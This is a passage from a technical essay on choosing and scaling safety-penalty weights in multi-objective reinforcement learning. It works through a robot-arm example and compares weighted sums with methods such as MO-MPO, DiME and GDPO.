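For the indifference test, the detour can serve as the safe default. Suppose the arm has a quicker route that skims the edge of the block and arrives at step 25. Usually it stays clear, but with probability q a joint strays inside for three steps. If the skimming route gains ΔG in task return over the detour, and a failure incurs a penalty of C, the two have equal expected totals when

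$$q = \frac{\Delta G}{w\,C}$$

With repeated bonuses, the skimming route gains 15 bonuses, or 1,500, and a failure brings a penalty of 30 before weighting. At a safety weight of 67, just enough to make the detour beat the direct path, the break-even value of q is about 75%. The arm would therefore earn more by skimming the block even if it entered the forbidden region on seven attempts out of ten. To make skimming the worse choice at a failure rate of one in a thousand, the designer would need a weight above 50,000.

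A single bonus with γ = 0.99 can also make a risky route worthwhile. The skimming route then gains about 11, against a discounted penalty of about 27 for a failure, so at a weight of 1 the break-even value of q is about 41%. The same weight was more than enough to deter the agent from the direct path, which was certain to enter the block. A designer who compares only routes with known outcomes will tend to set the weight too low, because the agent can also choose routes that enter the region only some of the time.

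### Longer lists of comparisons

Three or four trajectories are enough for one weight and one block. With more terms in the reward, a designer needs more comparisons and some way of keeping track of them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues turn the preference test into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which trajectory in each pair is better, and the score compares the answers with the order of the returns:

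$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs with equal returns where the person has a preference, and Y is the number with different returns where the person has none. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In their example, a car earns 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rank it below. The three outcomes and this policy make six pairs, and the reward orders five of them correctly, for a score of 0.67 (five right minus one wrong, divided by six). For a forbidden region, the list of wrongly ordered pairs is more useful than the score,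 because a single wrong pair may lead the agent to take a route through the region.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for a small grid world. They chose correctly 93% of the time with the score and 65% of the time without it. In the same grid world, scores based on 12 varied trajectories closely tracked scores based on 1,200.

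Choosing weights from scratch was harder. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. All of them saw the returns for 15 pairs of trajectories and an expert's preferences, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% of the time in the group without it. The groups were tiny and the standard errors were close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Still, the low figure for the group without the score suggests that correct returns don't help much when there are too many weights and pairs to keep in mind. Even with the score, participants changed their weights 44 times on average.

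The number of comparisons needed depends on their purpose. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used a vision-language model to judge agents in a racing game and tested whether a new reward's score could predict which trained agents the model would prefer. The predictions were clearly better than chance only after about 100 preferences had been collected. Predicting preferences is a harder test than matching the score from a larger sample, because it also depends on what the agent learns.

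Trajectories can also come from recorded behaviour. *PROF* (2025) ranks candidate rewards by how often an expert's trajectories receive more reward than other recorded trajectories and trajectories with added noise. For the arm, a designer could record a good detour and add noise to it until some joints enter the block. This would produce the near misses and brief violations that people tend to leave out when they write trajectories by hand.

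Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) do without recordings in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. They describe imagined trajectories only by their totals, such as the number of violations and the number of steps at the target. They ask which of two trajectories is better, using pairs that differ in at most two totals, then look for weights that fit the answers. In one version, a language model answers from a written description of the goals.

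They compared this with asking a language model to write the whole reward. On an insulin-dosing task, the model-written rewards had an average alignment score of 0.21 with the true reward, even when the model had a detailed description of that reward. Weights fitted to a language model's answers, based on the same description, scored 0.84. On one traffic task, however, the method did worse than asking the model to write the reward. Nobody has yet tested the method with human judges, who may find it hard to compare trajectories that could never happen.

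In the arm example, such answers set a minimum for the safety weight. Suppose the bonus repeats, and the designer prefers 60 steps at the target with no violations to 80 steps with one. The preferred trajectory earns 2,000 less in bonuses and avoids a penalty of 10 before weighting, so the safety weight must exceed 200. If the designer would give up all 80 steps to avoid that violation, the weight must exceed 800. If the designer would also give them up to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of the violation, it must exceed 800,000. If the designer would give them up however small the chance, no finite weight is large enough.

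## Putting the rewards on a known scale

The weights in the arm example all assume a penalty of 10 per violation. With a penalty of 1, each would have to be ten times larger, because multiplying a reward by a constant c has the same effect on the weighted sum as multiplying its weight by c:

$$w_{safe}\,(c\,r_{safe}) = (c\,w_{safe})\,r_{safe}$$

Someone who finds "safety weight: 6" in a configuration file therefore can't tell whether 6 is high or low without reading the reward code, including the units of any distance reward. Weights are easiest to interpret when each step and each violation carries a penalty of 1, as in the first example with the three paths.

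### Per-step size and episode totals

Comparing the two rewards on a single step can be misleading. Suppose the task reward is minus the hand's distance from the target in metres, each violation has a penalty of 10, both weights are 1 and an episode lasts 500 steps. One arm stops outside the block with its hand 0.2 metres from the target. Another reaches the target at step 20 after two violations. The penalty for one violation is 50 times the first arm's loss on a single step. But over the remaining 480 steps, the first arm loses a total of 96, while the second arm loses only 20 for its two violations.

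The reward scale therefore also depends on the length of the episode and the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the loss of 96 shrinks to about 20, roughly equal to the penalty for the two violations. At γ = 0.999, it is about 76. A designer who raises γ to make the agent plan further ahead can make the forbidden region much more attractive. Halving the simulator's time step can have the same effect, because it doubles the number of distance rewards per second, and a penalty that applies only once, on entry, stays the same.

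A large total does no harm by itself, though, since comparing the reference trajectories cancels whatever two routes both earn.

### A choice that flips when one reward grows

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang et al., 2020) shows the effect of relative scale with an agent that makes a single choice between left, up and right. Each action earns two rewards. Left earns 1 on the first objective and 4 on the second, or (1, 4). The rewards for up and right are assumed here to be (3, 3) and (4, 1), which reproduce every choice reported in the paper. The agent maximises a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.1 on the first objective and 0.9 on the second.

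| Action | Rewards | Weighted sum | Rewards, first × 20 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 4) | 3.7 | (20, 4) | 5.6 |
| Up | (3, 3) | 3.0 | (60, 3) | 8.7 |
| Right | (4, 1) | 1.3 | (80, 1) | 8.9 |

With the original rewards, the agent went left, which was the best action for the second objective. After the researchers multiplied the first reward by 20, the agent went right, which was the worst action for the second objective, even though the weights still favoured that objective nine to one.

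If the second objective is safety, the safety weight is 9. In the original problem, the agent chooses left at any safety weight above 2. After the rescaling, it needs a weight above 10 to prefer up to right and above 40 to choose left. Both thresholds are 20 times higher than before, as the equation at the start of the section implies.

### Absolute scale and random policies

Under maximum-entropy learning, the agent's behaviour depends on the absolute size of the rewards as well as their ratio. If a safe action has a Q-value higher than a forbidden one by Δ, and these are the only two actions, the agent picks the forbidden one with probability

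$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta/\tau}}$$

At a temperature τ of 1, a gap of 2 leaves a 12% chance of the forbidden action, while a gap of 20 leaves almost none. The number of forbidden actions matters as well, because each one receives its own share of the probability:

| Gap in Q-value | One forbidden action | 100 forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 99% |
| 2 | 12% | 93% |
| 20 | 2 in a billion | 2 in ten million |

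A small probability also builds up over an episode. If an arm moving along the edge of the block has a 12% chance of entering it on each of ten steps, it will enter at least once 72% of the time.

Multiplying both rewards by ten reduces violations only if the safe action already has the higher total. The multiplication turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 20, so if the forbidden action is ahead by 2, the agent goes from picking it 88% of the time to picking it nearly always. The designer therefore needs to get the relative scale right first, then choose the absolute scale, or the temperature, to suit the acceptable violation rate.

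Rietz and colleagues used soft Q-learning for the arm baseline, so both kinds of scale affected its behaviour. Their soft actor-critic baseline is also sensitive to both, because that algorithm fits a bell-shaped distribution over actions to the exponential of the Q-values.

### Clipping and running normalisation

An agent may train on different numbers from the ones in the reward function, even if the designer worked those out carefully. Neural networks learn more reliably from numbers of moderate size, so training code often rescales or clips rewards before the agent receives them.

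Clipping replaces any reward beyond a limit with the limit. If the code clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a penalty of 10 becomes a penalty of 1, while a distance reward of −0.5 stays the same. The penalty drops from 20 times the size of the distance reward to twice its size. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would change nothing, which can puzzle a designer who is watching the agent's behaviour and not the clipped rewards.

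Running normalisation divides rewards by a continually updated estimate of their spread. Gymnasium, a library of training environments, has a wrapper that scales rewards so that their moving average keeps a roughly fixed variance. Dividing the whole weighted sum by one number doesn't change the ratio of the task reward to the safety reward, but it does change the absolute scale, and therefore how random a maximum-entropy policy is.

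The combination of normalisation and clipping is harder to notice. VecNormalize, a wrapper in the reinforcement-learning library Stable-Baselines3, normalises rewards by default and clips them to a maximum absolute value, according to its documentation. A designer who adds the wrapper only to normalise the agent's observations will therefore normalise the rewards too, unless they switch that off.

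Suppose the cap is 10, each step carries a penalty of 1 and each violation a penalty of 1,000. Early in training, the arm violates often and the running estimate of spread is 1,000. After division, a step counts for 0.001 and a violation for 1, so a violation still counts as much as 1,000 steps. Later the arm mostly stays out of the region, which lowers the estimate to 25. A step now counts for 0.04. A violation would count for 40, but the cap reduces it to 10, so it counts only as much as 250 steps, a quarter of what was intended.

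The largest penalty that can pass through unclipped, in the units of the original reward, is the cap multiplied by the current estimate of spread. A designer can log that product during training and check that it stays above the penalty. It is just as important to log the raw task and safety returns separately, before any wrapper modifies them, because otherwise the training curves won't show the change.

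Normalising each reward separately, before adding them, has the opposite effect. If a violation with penalty P happens on a fraction p of steps, the standard deviation of the safety reward is P√(p(1 − p)), and the normalised penalty is

$$\frac{P}{P\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

P, the size of the original penalty, cancels out, so the normalised penalty for a violation depends only on how rare violations are. It is 2 when half of all steps are violations, about 10 when one in a hundred is, and 100 when one in ten thousand is. A safety weight applied after this kind of normalisation still has an effect, but the penalty that a given weight produces changes as the agent's behaviour changes.

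### Limiting each objective's influence

Abdolmaleki and colleagues propose multi-objective maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MO-MPO), a method designed so that the scale of the rewards does not matter. The designer replaces each objective's weight with a limit ε on how far that objective may move the policy in one update.

The first step of an update is to learn a separate Q-function for each objective. Each one assumes that the current policy will go on choosing the actions, which avoids the illusion of control. The second step is to work out, for each objective k, the action distribution that this objective alone would favour:

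$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{old}(a \mid s)\,\exp\bigl(Q_k(s,a)/\eta_k\bigr)$$

Each distribution must stay within an average distance of ε_k from the old policy, where distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The third step fits one new policy to all of these distributions at once, with a further limit on how much the policy as a whole may change.

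The temperature η_k removes the scale. The algorithm does not treat it as a setting but computes it from the limit, by minimising

$$\eta\,\varepsilon_k + \eta\;E_s \log E_{a \sim \pi_{old}} \exp\bigl(Q_k(s,a)/\eta\bigr)$$

over η. If someone multiplies the reward by 20, every Q_k grows by a factor of 20. Putting 20η in place of η then gives the original expression times 20, so the minimum lies at a temperature 20 times higher. The ratio Q_k/η_k comes out the same, and so does q_k. In the three-action problem, MO-MPO learned the same policies before and after the rescaling.

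The ratio between the limits is what matters. The authors usually choose values between 0.001 and 0.1. Large limits can destabilise training because early Q-values are unreliable, and small limits slow it down. They advise giving the task a larger limit than any penalty, since an agent that gives most weight to penalties can avoid them by not moving. For a forbidden region, the designer would want the penalty to have the larger limit, and would have to watch for an arm that stays still.

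Giving safety a larger limit than the task still does not give it strict priority. Suppose the agent has a safe action, which safety favours, and a forbidden one, which the task favours, and that the limits are 0.01 for safety and 0.002 for the task. If the agent starts out equally likely to take either action, the safety distribution puts 57% on the safe action and the task distribution puts 53% on the forbidden one. The single policy that best fits both distributions is their average, which puts about 52% on the safe action. Further updates make the safe action more likely until the probability of the forbidden action settles at about 0.5%, where the task's pull towards it balances safety's pull away from it. The designer could remove that 0.5% only by setting the task's limit to zero, and the agent would then learn nothing about the task.

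That 0.5% is the same whether a violation carries a penalty of 1 or of a million. Scale invariance discards the information about how bad a violation is compared with a delay. (Differences within the safety reward survive. One temperature covers all states, so safety moves the policy most in the states where the gaps in its Q-values are largest.)

### Tests on simulated and real robots

The MO-MPO paper compares MO-MPO with a version of the same algorithm that maximises a weighted sum. In the most direct test of scale, a simulated humanoid had to run while keeping its actions small. When the penalty on large actions was multiplied by ten, with the weights and limits unchanged, the agents trained on the weighted sum no longer earned a high task reward, but the MO-MPO agents still did.

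The authors measure results by hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the best policies found and a fixed, poor reference point. A larger area means that the policies are better or more varied. Numbers are comparable only within a row:

| Test | Weighted sum | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running, original penalty | 5.0 million | 5.9 million |
| Humanoid running, tenfold penalty | 26 million | 69 million |
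| Robot hand pressing a block | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Robot hand turning a dial | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Robot hand lifting and orienting a peg | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Humanoid following motion capture | 3.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.41 × 10⁻⁶ |

The tenfold penalty stretches one side of the area, and the authors moved the reference point to match. Agents that behaved exactly as before would therefore score ten times as much, or 50 million for the weighted sum and 59 million for MO-MPO. Compared with these figures, the weighted sum lost about half its area and MO-MPO lost none. MO-MPO's apparent gain is probably variation between runs, because the authors trained only three agents per setting.

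Dividing the penalty's weight by ten would have restored almost exactly the original objective, so the test measures the harm done when a designer doesn't know the scale has changed. It does not show that a weighted sum can't solve the task. With the scale unchanged, MO-MPO's advantage was much smaller, at about 1% and 7% on the two robot-hand tasks with a penalty for hitting objects at high speed.

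*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* offers a reason why fixed weights might do worse even then. The rewards an agent collects depend on its policy, which changes during training, so the relative scale of the two rewards shifts and the same weights represent different preferences at different times. MO-MPO adjusts for this by recomputing its temperatures at every update. The explanation is reasonable, but the paper offers it only as a possibility.

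*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* also reports a test in which a real Sawyer arm learned to insert a peg into a hole with as little force on its wrist as possible. With MO-MPO, using limits of 0.1 for the task and 0.05 for force, the arm improved on both objectives throughout training. With the weighted sum, it at first learned only one of the two objectives, both when the weights were 0.95 for the task and 0.05 for force and when they were 0.8 and 0.2. According to the paper's project page, an arm trained on the weighted sum began by bumping the peg against the side of the hole to find it, while the MO-MPO arm positioned the peg above the hole first. Of these tests, this is the closest to a robot that must avoid contact, but it had one training run per setting and covered only two pairs of weights.

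On the motion-capture task, the weighted sum had a 13% larger hypervolume than MO-MPO. A simulated humanoid had to imitate recorded human movement on five objectives, such as matching joint angles and joint speeds. The authors argue that the weighted sum gained its extra hypervolume from policies nobody would want, which matched joint speeds either very well or very badly. They also report that the MO-MPO humanoid moved with less jitter. Both points may be right, but the comparison was uneven. They varied only the joint-speed weight for the weighted sum, over a 50-fold range, which would naturally produce extremes on that objective. The five objectives are also mostly compatible, so the task is weak evidence about a conflict like the one between a shortcut and a forbidden block.

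### Putting the weights back

*On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a later method, DiME, that brings back weights. The algorithm computes one action distribution per objective as before, but the designer's preferences are now set by the weights it uses to fit the new policy to those distributions, not by the limits. In a single state, a weight of 0.9 on safety makes the new policy a mixture of 90% of the safety distribution and 10% of the task distribution. The scale of the rewards still cancels, provided that the algorithm computes each temperature from a limit on KL divergence.

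The authors repeated the tenfold test on the running humanoid with two weight settings and three runs for each. DiME performed about equally well with the original and the larger penalty. With the weighted sum, a penalty weight of 0.05 originally gave better results than 0.01, but after the rescaling, agents trained with 0.05 earned no task reward.

A scale-free weight is easier to choose, as the weight searches on the humanoid tasks show. The DiME experiments kept the task's weight at 1 and varied the penalty's from 0.3 to 1.5, so the two weights were of similar size. For the weighted sum, the search had to be between 0 and 0.15. In another experiment, agents learned humanoid tasks while staying close to an existing policy, and none of the nonzero weights tried with the weighted sum did better than learning from scratch. The DiME paper attributes this to the difference in scales and says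 that a finer search between 0 and 0.25 would be necessary.

DiME doesn't give a strict priority either. In the two-action example, with 90% of the weight on safety and both limits at DiME's default of 0.1, the forbidden action still has a probability of about 0.7%.

### Several rewards in language-model training

Developers of language models have met the same problem, because they often train one model on separate rewards for correctness, length, format and safety. Scale has not always mattered in their work. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained small models on scores for about a dozen principles, such as factuality and toxicity, and found no clear difference between seven ways of combining them. One of the seven was the geometric mean, which is scale-invariant because multiplying one positive score by a constant multiplies every total by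 the same factor. But all the scores came from similar models trained in the same way, so their scales were probably close already, and some of the principles were strongly correlated. A distance reward and a region penalty are neither close in scale nor strongly correlated.

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and adds up the rewards for each. It then subtracts the group's mean total from each answer's total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. The division removes the overall scale, but GRPO has already added the rewards together by then, so a reward with larger numbers still dominates. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling individual rewards can change which answers GRPO prefers, and presents a variant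 whose preferences don't depend on the scale of each reward.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward within the group first and add the results afterwards:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here j is the answer and k is the reward. A final normalisation over the whole batch keeps the totals from growing as the designer adds rewards.

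Suppose someone trains the arm this way with eight attempts per group, and only one attempt reaches the target, going through the block with one violation. With a bonus of 100 and a penalty of 10, GRPO computes a total of 90 for that attempt and 0 for the others, and gives it an advantage of +2.47. Training then strongly encourages the arm to enter the block. GDPO gives the attempt +2.47 for the task and −2.47 for safety, which cancel at equal weights, so any safety weight above 1 discourages it. This protects against a badly scaled penalty. But if the designer deliberately set the penalty to 1,000, GRPO would give the attempt −2.47, while GDPO would still give it zero. If all eight attempts had one violation each, the safety term would be zero for every attempt under either method.

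In tests, GDPO did somewhat better than GRPO. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 53.1% of problems correctly when trained with GDPO and 50.2% when trained with GRPO. It exceeded the limit on 0.2% of its answers with GDPO and 2.1% with GRPO.

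Both rewards in that test were 0 or 1, but the equal scales did not make the weights work as priorities. To favour correctness, Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, but the share of overlong answers on AIME hardly changed. It clearly rose only at 0.25. They explain that short answers are much easier to learn than correct ones, so the model learns to be brief first, largely regardless of the weights. Staying still may likewise be much easier for an arm to learn than finding a way around the block, or the direct path may be easier to learn than either, and matching the scales would not change that.

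Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Accuracy on AIME rose to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose to 12.3%, as expected when length has lower priority than correctness. Changing the weight also had steadier effects under this scheme. The equivalent for the arm would be giving the bonus for reaching the target only in episodes without a violation.

Later papers have also used GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) describes a model that answers questions with a search engine and trains on a weighted sum of normalised advantages. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on agents that care for people with dementia, notes that GDPO helps with safety because a reward with little variance but a consistent signal, such as one for safety violations, gets large normalised advantages. (By the same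 arithmetic, trivial differences between answers that are all safe get large advantages too.) The paper also lists a limitation, that GDPO treats safety as only one of five normalised rewards. With equal weights and eight attempts per group, an attempt that commits the group's only violation loses 2.47 from its advantage, but the other four rewards can together add as much as 9.9.

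## Choosing the safety weight

Once both rewards are on a known scale, a designer can tell what a safety weight means but still has to choose one. If the designer can say how much task reward would justify a violation, that amount determines the weight. If safety must have strict priority, some weight will always achieve this in a problem with finitely many states and actions. There may be no such weight in a problem like the arm's, where joint angles vary continuously.

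### A weight that is high enough

Suppose the arm has finitely many states and actions and every episode lasts a fixed number of steps. Then there are finitely many deterministic policies. Let S be the best safety return that any of them achieves. Because there are finitely many policies, there is a smallest amount by which a less safe policy falls short of S. Let d be that amount, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest task returns.

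Now compare a policy π₀ that achieves S with a less safe policy π. The less safe policy can gain at most R on the task and loses at least d on safety, so

$$\bigl(J_{task}(\pi_0) + w\,J_{safe}(\pi_0)\bigr) - \bigl(J_{task}(\pi) + w\,J_{safe}(\pi)\bigr) \ge w\,d - R$$

When w is greater than R/d, the right-hand side is positive, so every policy that achieves S has a higher weighted sum than every policy that doesn't. The policies that achieve S all have the same safety return, so the one with the highest task return has the highest weighted sum. Lexicographic priority would choose the same policy. A randomized policy can't do better, because its weighted sum is an average of the weighted sums of deterministic policies.

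Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, prove a similar theorem for an agent that pursues its own goal under ethical rules. They raise the weight on the ethical rewards until every unethical policy scores worse than an ethical one. The theorem assumes that the agent can comply fully with the rules.

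For the arm, suppose the bonus of 100 repeats on every step at the target. In 100 steps the arm can earn at most 10,000, so R is about 10,000. If the least unsafe policy always commits one violation per episode, with a penalty of 10, then d = 10 and any weight above 1,000 is enough. But if the arm's motion is slightly random, some policy may commit a single violation in only one episode out of 1,000. Its expected penalty is then 0.01 per episode, so d falls to 0.01 and the bound rises to 1,000,000.

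The bound is usually much higher than necessary, because it allows for a policy that combines the smallest lapse with the largest possible gain. The exact threshold is the largest ratio of task return gained to safety return lost:

$$w^{*} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{J_{task}(\pi) - J_{task}(\pi^{*})}{S - J_{safe}(\pi)}$$

Here π* is the best policy among the safest ones, and the maximum runs over all the less safe policies. For example, suppose the arm takes the route that skims the block and strays inside in one attempt out of 1,000. The weight must then be above 50,000 for π* to score higher than that route. The route's expected loss is 0.03, and using that as d would give a bound of about 333,000.

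Very large weights also cause numerical problems. At a weight of 1,000,000, each violation subtracts 10 million from the total. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers of that size to the nearest whole unit, so small differences in the distance reward disappear when the total includes a future violation. A neural network's estimation errors are normally far larger than this rounding error.

### Risks that can shrink to nothing

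In a continuous problem there may be no smallest lapse. Suppose the arm can pass the block at any distance, and that a margin of 10 centimetres carries no risk. Cutting x centimetres off the margin gains x units of task return, but it also brings a probability of 0.001x² of one violation, with a penalty of 1. The net gain from cutting the margin is

$$x - 0.001\,w\,x^2$$

which is largest at x = 500/w. At a weight of 1,000, the best policy cuts half a centimetre and has a violation in one attempt out of 4,000. At 10,000, it cuts half a millimetre and has a violation in one out of 400,000. No finite weight makes the full margin the best choice, although each tenfold increase reduces the risk a hundredfold.

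The result depends on how quickly the risk grows. If the probability were 0.001x instead, the net gain would be x(1 − 0.001w), and any weight above 1,000 would make the arm keep its full margin. A weighted sum can therefore work in a continuous problem, but the designer would need to know how quickly the risk grows when x is very close to zero, where the risk is hardest to measure.

A more general result, which economists associate with Gérard Debreu's work in the 1950s, is that no numerical score can rank every pair of returns lexicographically when safety return and task return can each take any value in a range. Suppose that a score U did. For each safety return s, U(s, 1) would be higher than U(s, 0), which leaves a gap between them. An outcome with a higher safety return scores higher whatever its task return is, so the gaps for different values of s can't overlap. Each gap contains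 at least one fraction, so every value of s would have a different fraction. But all the fractions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no such list is long enough to supply a different fraction for every value of s in a continuous range, so U can't exist.

This rules out a score that ranks every outcome correctly. But training only requires the best policy to score highest, and a finite weight can sometimes achieve this, as in the example where the risk was 0.001x.

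Strict priority also conflicts with the continuity axiom of utility theory, which states that a rational agent always has an indifference point. Knox and colleagues explain that the indifference test for driving rewards relies on this axiom. A designer with a strict priority has no such point if the gamble can end in a violation and the safe default can't. Anyone who finds the axiom convincing should therefore give violations a very large penalty instead of an infinite one.

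### Whether a single reward is enough

Researchers disagree about whether a single number can represent several objectives. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, such as knowledge, learning and perception. They argue that when an agent has several objectives, a single reward can represent a weighted combination of them.

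Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted combinations limit the solutions an agent can find. An animal, for example, must manage hunger, thirst and pain, but an agent with a single reward can pursue only one such drive or a fixed mixture. Vamplew and colleagues argue for agents that keep the rewards separate and can then optimise any measure of how good a combination of rewards is, including strict priority.

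For a forbidden region, the bound of R/d supports Silver and colleagues in principle, at least in finite problems. It doesn't help much in practice, because the designer can't compute it without knowing the smallest lapse that any policy could commit, and the bound changes with the layout and the length of the episode. Roy, Girgis and colleagues make a similar point in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They argue that even if every task can in principle be written as one reward, nothing guarantees that the reward has a simple form, so designers needn't restrict themselves to a single reward.

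Drago and colleagues raise a different problem for single rewards. They let an expert label two trajectories as incomparable, which people may want to do when one is faster and the other is safer. With a single score, one trajectory must rank above the other or the two must tie, so representing incomparability takes a utility with several dimensions. A designer with a strict priority doesn't have this problem, because a lexicographic order ranks every pair.

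### Compromises that no weight selects

A weighted sum can also miss compromises that the designer would have liked, as it missed the path that clipped a corner of the block. Suppose the arm can cross the block, take a slightly risky detour or stay still:

| Option | Safety return | Task return | Total at w = 5 | Total at w = 10 | Total at w = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | −10 | 100 | 50 | 0 | −50 |
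| Risky detour | −5 | 30 | 5 | −20 | −45 |
| Staying still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detour beats crossing only at weights above 14 and beats staying still only at weights below 6, so no weight makes the detour the best option. As the designer raises the weight, the agent crosses until the weight reaches 10 and then stops moving. Trying values closer to the switch, such as 9.9 and 10.1, won't produce the detour.

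This happens because a mixture of the other two options is better than the detour. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between crossing and staying still would average −5 on safety, the same as the detour, and 50 on the task, compared with the detour's 30. If the detour earned 60 on the task, it would beat the mixture, and the agent would choose it at any weight between 8 and 12. Researchers call a Pareto front non-convex when it includes policies, like the original detour, that are worse than a mixture of other policies.

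Nguyen (2018) gives an example in *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* in which a submarine looks for treasure and loses 1 for every move. Its best options are a treasure worth 1 after three moves, one worth 26.25 after five and one worth 100 after seven. The middle treasure beats the small one only if the penalty for a move is weighted at less than about 12.6 units of treasure, and it beats the large one only if the penalty is weighted at more than about 36.9, so no weight makes it the best choice. Nguyen got the agent to choose it by first capping the treasure value at 20. The two larger treasures then counted equally, and the agent preferred the nearer one.

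A fully safe path doesn't have this problem. If the arm's detour is fully safe, with returns of 0 and 30, it beats staying still at any weight and beats crossing at any weight above 7. The same holds in any finite problem, because the safest policies have the highest safety return, and a large enough weight always selects the best of them. A non-convex front can therefore explain why an agent never settles on a compromise, but not why it ignores a fully safe path. An agent that ignores one either has too low a weight or hasn't learned the path.

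### Weights that are too high

An arm that has only started to learn can't follow the detour cleanly. Suppose that it enters the block in half of its attempts, for one step each time. Its detour then has returns of −5 and 30, the same as the risky detour in the table. The detour becomes clean only with practice, so the weights that favour it change during training:

| Expected violations per detour | Expected penalty | Weights that favour the detour |
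|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | None |
| 0.1 | 1 | 7.8 to 30 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 7.1 to 300 |
| 0 | 0 | Any above 7 |

Above the upper limit, the arm does better by staying still. At a weight of 1,000, the detour is worth attempting only once the arm averages fewer than three violations per 1,000 attempts, and the arm can't get that good without practising. A weight that makes the final objective correct can therefore stop the arm from ever learning the behaviour that scores best under that objective. Knox and colleagues describe the same problem for cars, where an agent facing a heavy collision penalty can learn, correctly, that it drives too badly to do better than staying parked.

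*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) offers direct evidence of this. The researchers added a penalty for large actions to 15 simulated control tasks. An agent can avoid this penalty completely by doing nothing. Each task gave a reward between 0 and 1 per step and the penalty ranged from 0 to 1, so at a weight of 1 the largest penalty cancelled the best possible reward. At that weight, agents trained on the full reward from the start failed to learn several tasks, including spinning an object with a finger and making a simulated walker run. Most of their score came from keeping their actions small.

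Roy and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a video-game character to reach a goal under five behavioural rules at once. The character followed the rules but made no progress towards the goal, although it could handle each rule separately. The algorithm adjusted the weights itself during training, so the problem isn't limited to weights that a designer picks badly.

An agent can avoid penalties by staying still, but Roy and colleagues note that one that keeps receiving them may instead try to end the episode as soon as possible. For instance, if the arm's episode ends when a joint exceeds its range, a heavy penalty on every step inside the block could teach an arm that is already inside to push a joint past its range.

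### Raising the penalty in stages

Knox and colleagues suggest choosing a final weight that reflects the risk that would be acceptable in real use, then starting training with a much smaller weight and raising it as the agent improves. Because the agent ends up training on the intended reward, the temporary weights don't change which policy is best. They also mention starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

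In the arm example, a low starting weight lets the arm practise moving. By the time the weight passes 7, a skilled arm may be able to take the detour with few violations. But at weights below 7, crossing the forbidden region gives a higher total reward than the detour, so the arm learns the wrong route while it learns to control its joints and reach the target.

Freitag and colleagues tested a simpler, two-stage version. Their agent first trains on the task reward alone, then switches all at once to the full weighted sum. It switches once the policy has done well according to its own Q-function for 20,000 steps in a row. The program stores both rewards for every past step, so the agent can keep learning from old experience after the switch.

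Each agent trained for two million steps at a penalty weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, with four runs per setting. At a weight of 0, the staged and ordinary agents did about equally well, as expected. At a weight of 1, the staged agents matched or beat the ordinary ones on the task in nearly every case. On the finger-spinning task, the staged agents switched stages after about 303,000 steps on average. Staging made no difference on tasks that the agents couldn't learn even without the penalty.

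The benefit came mostly from learning the task first. Performance fell substantially when the researchers reset the neural networks at the switch, but hardly changed when they kept the networks and deleted the stored experience.

They also trained a simulated mobile robot to reach a goal among obstacles while keeping to a reference speed, driving smoothly and staying near a planned path. They tried eight weights from 0 to 1 on these three requirements. The staged version of soft actor-critic kept a high success rate at every weight, while the ordinary version did worse as the weight rose. To compare the runs, they scored every agent with a weight of 0.1, but the staged agents that scored best had trained with a weight of about 0.2. The best weight for training can therefore differ from the weight in the designer's intended objective.

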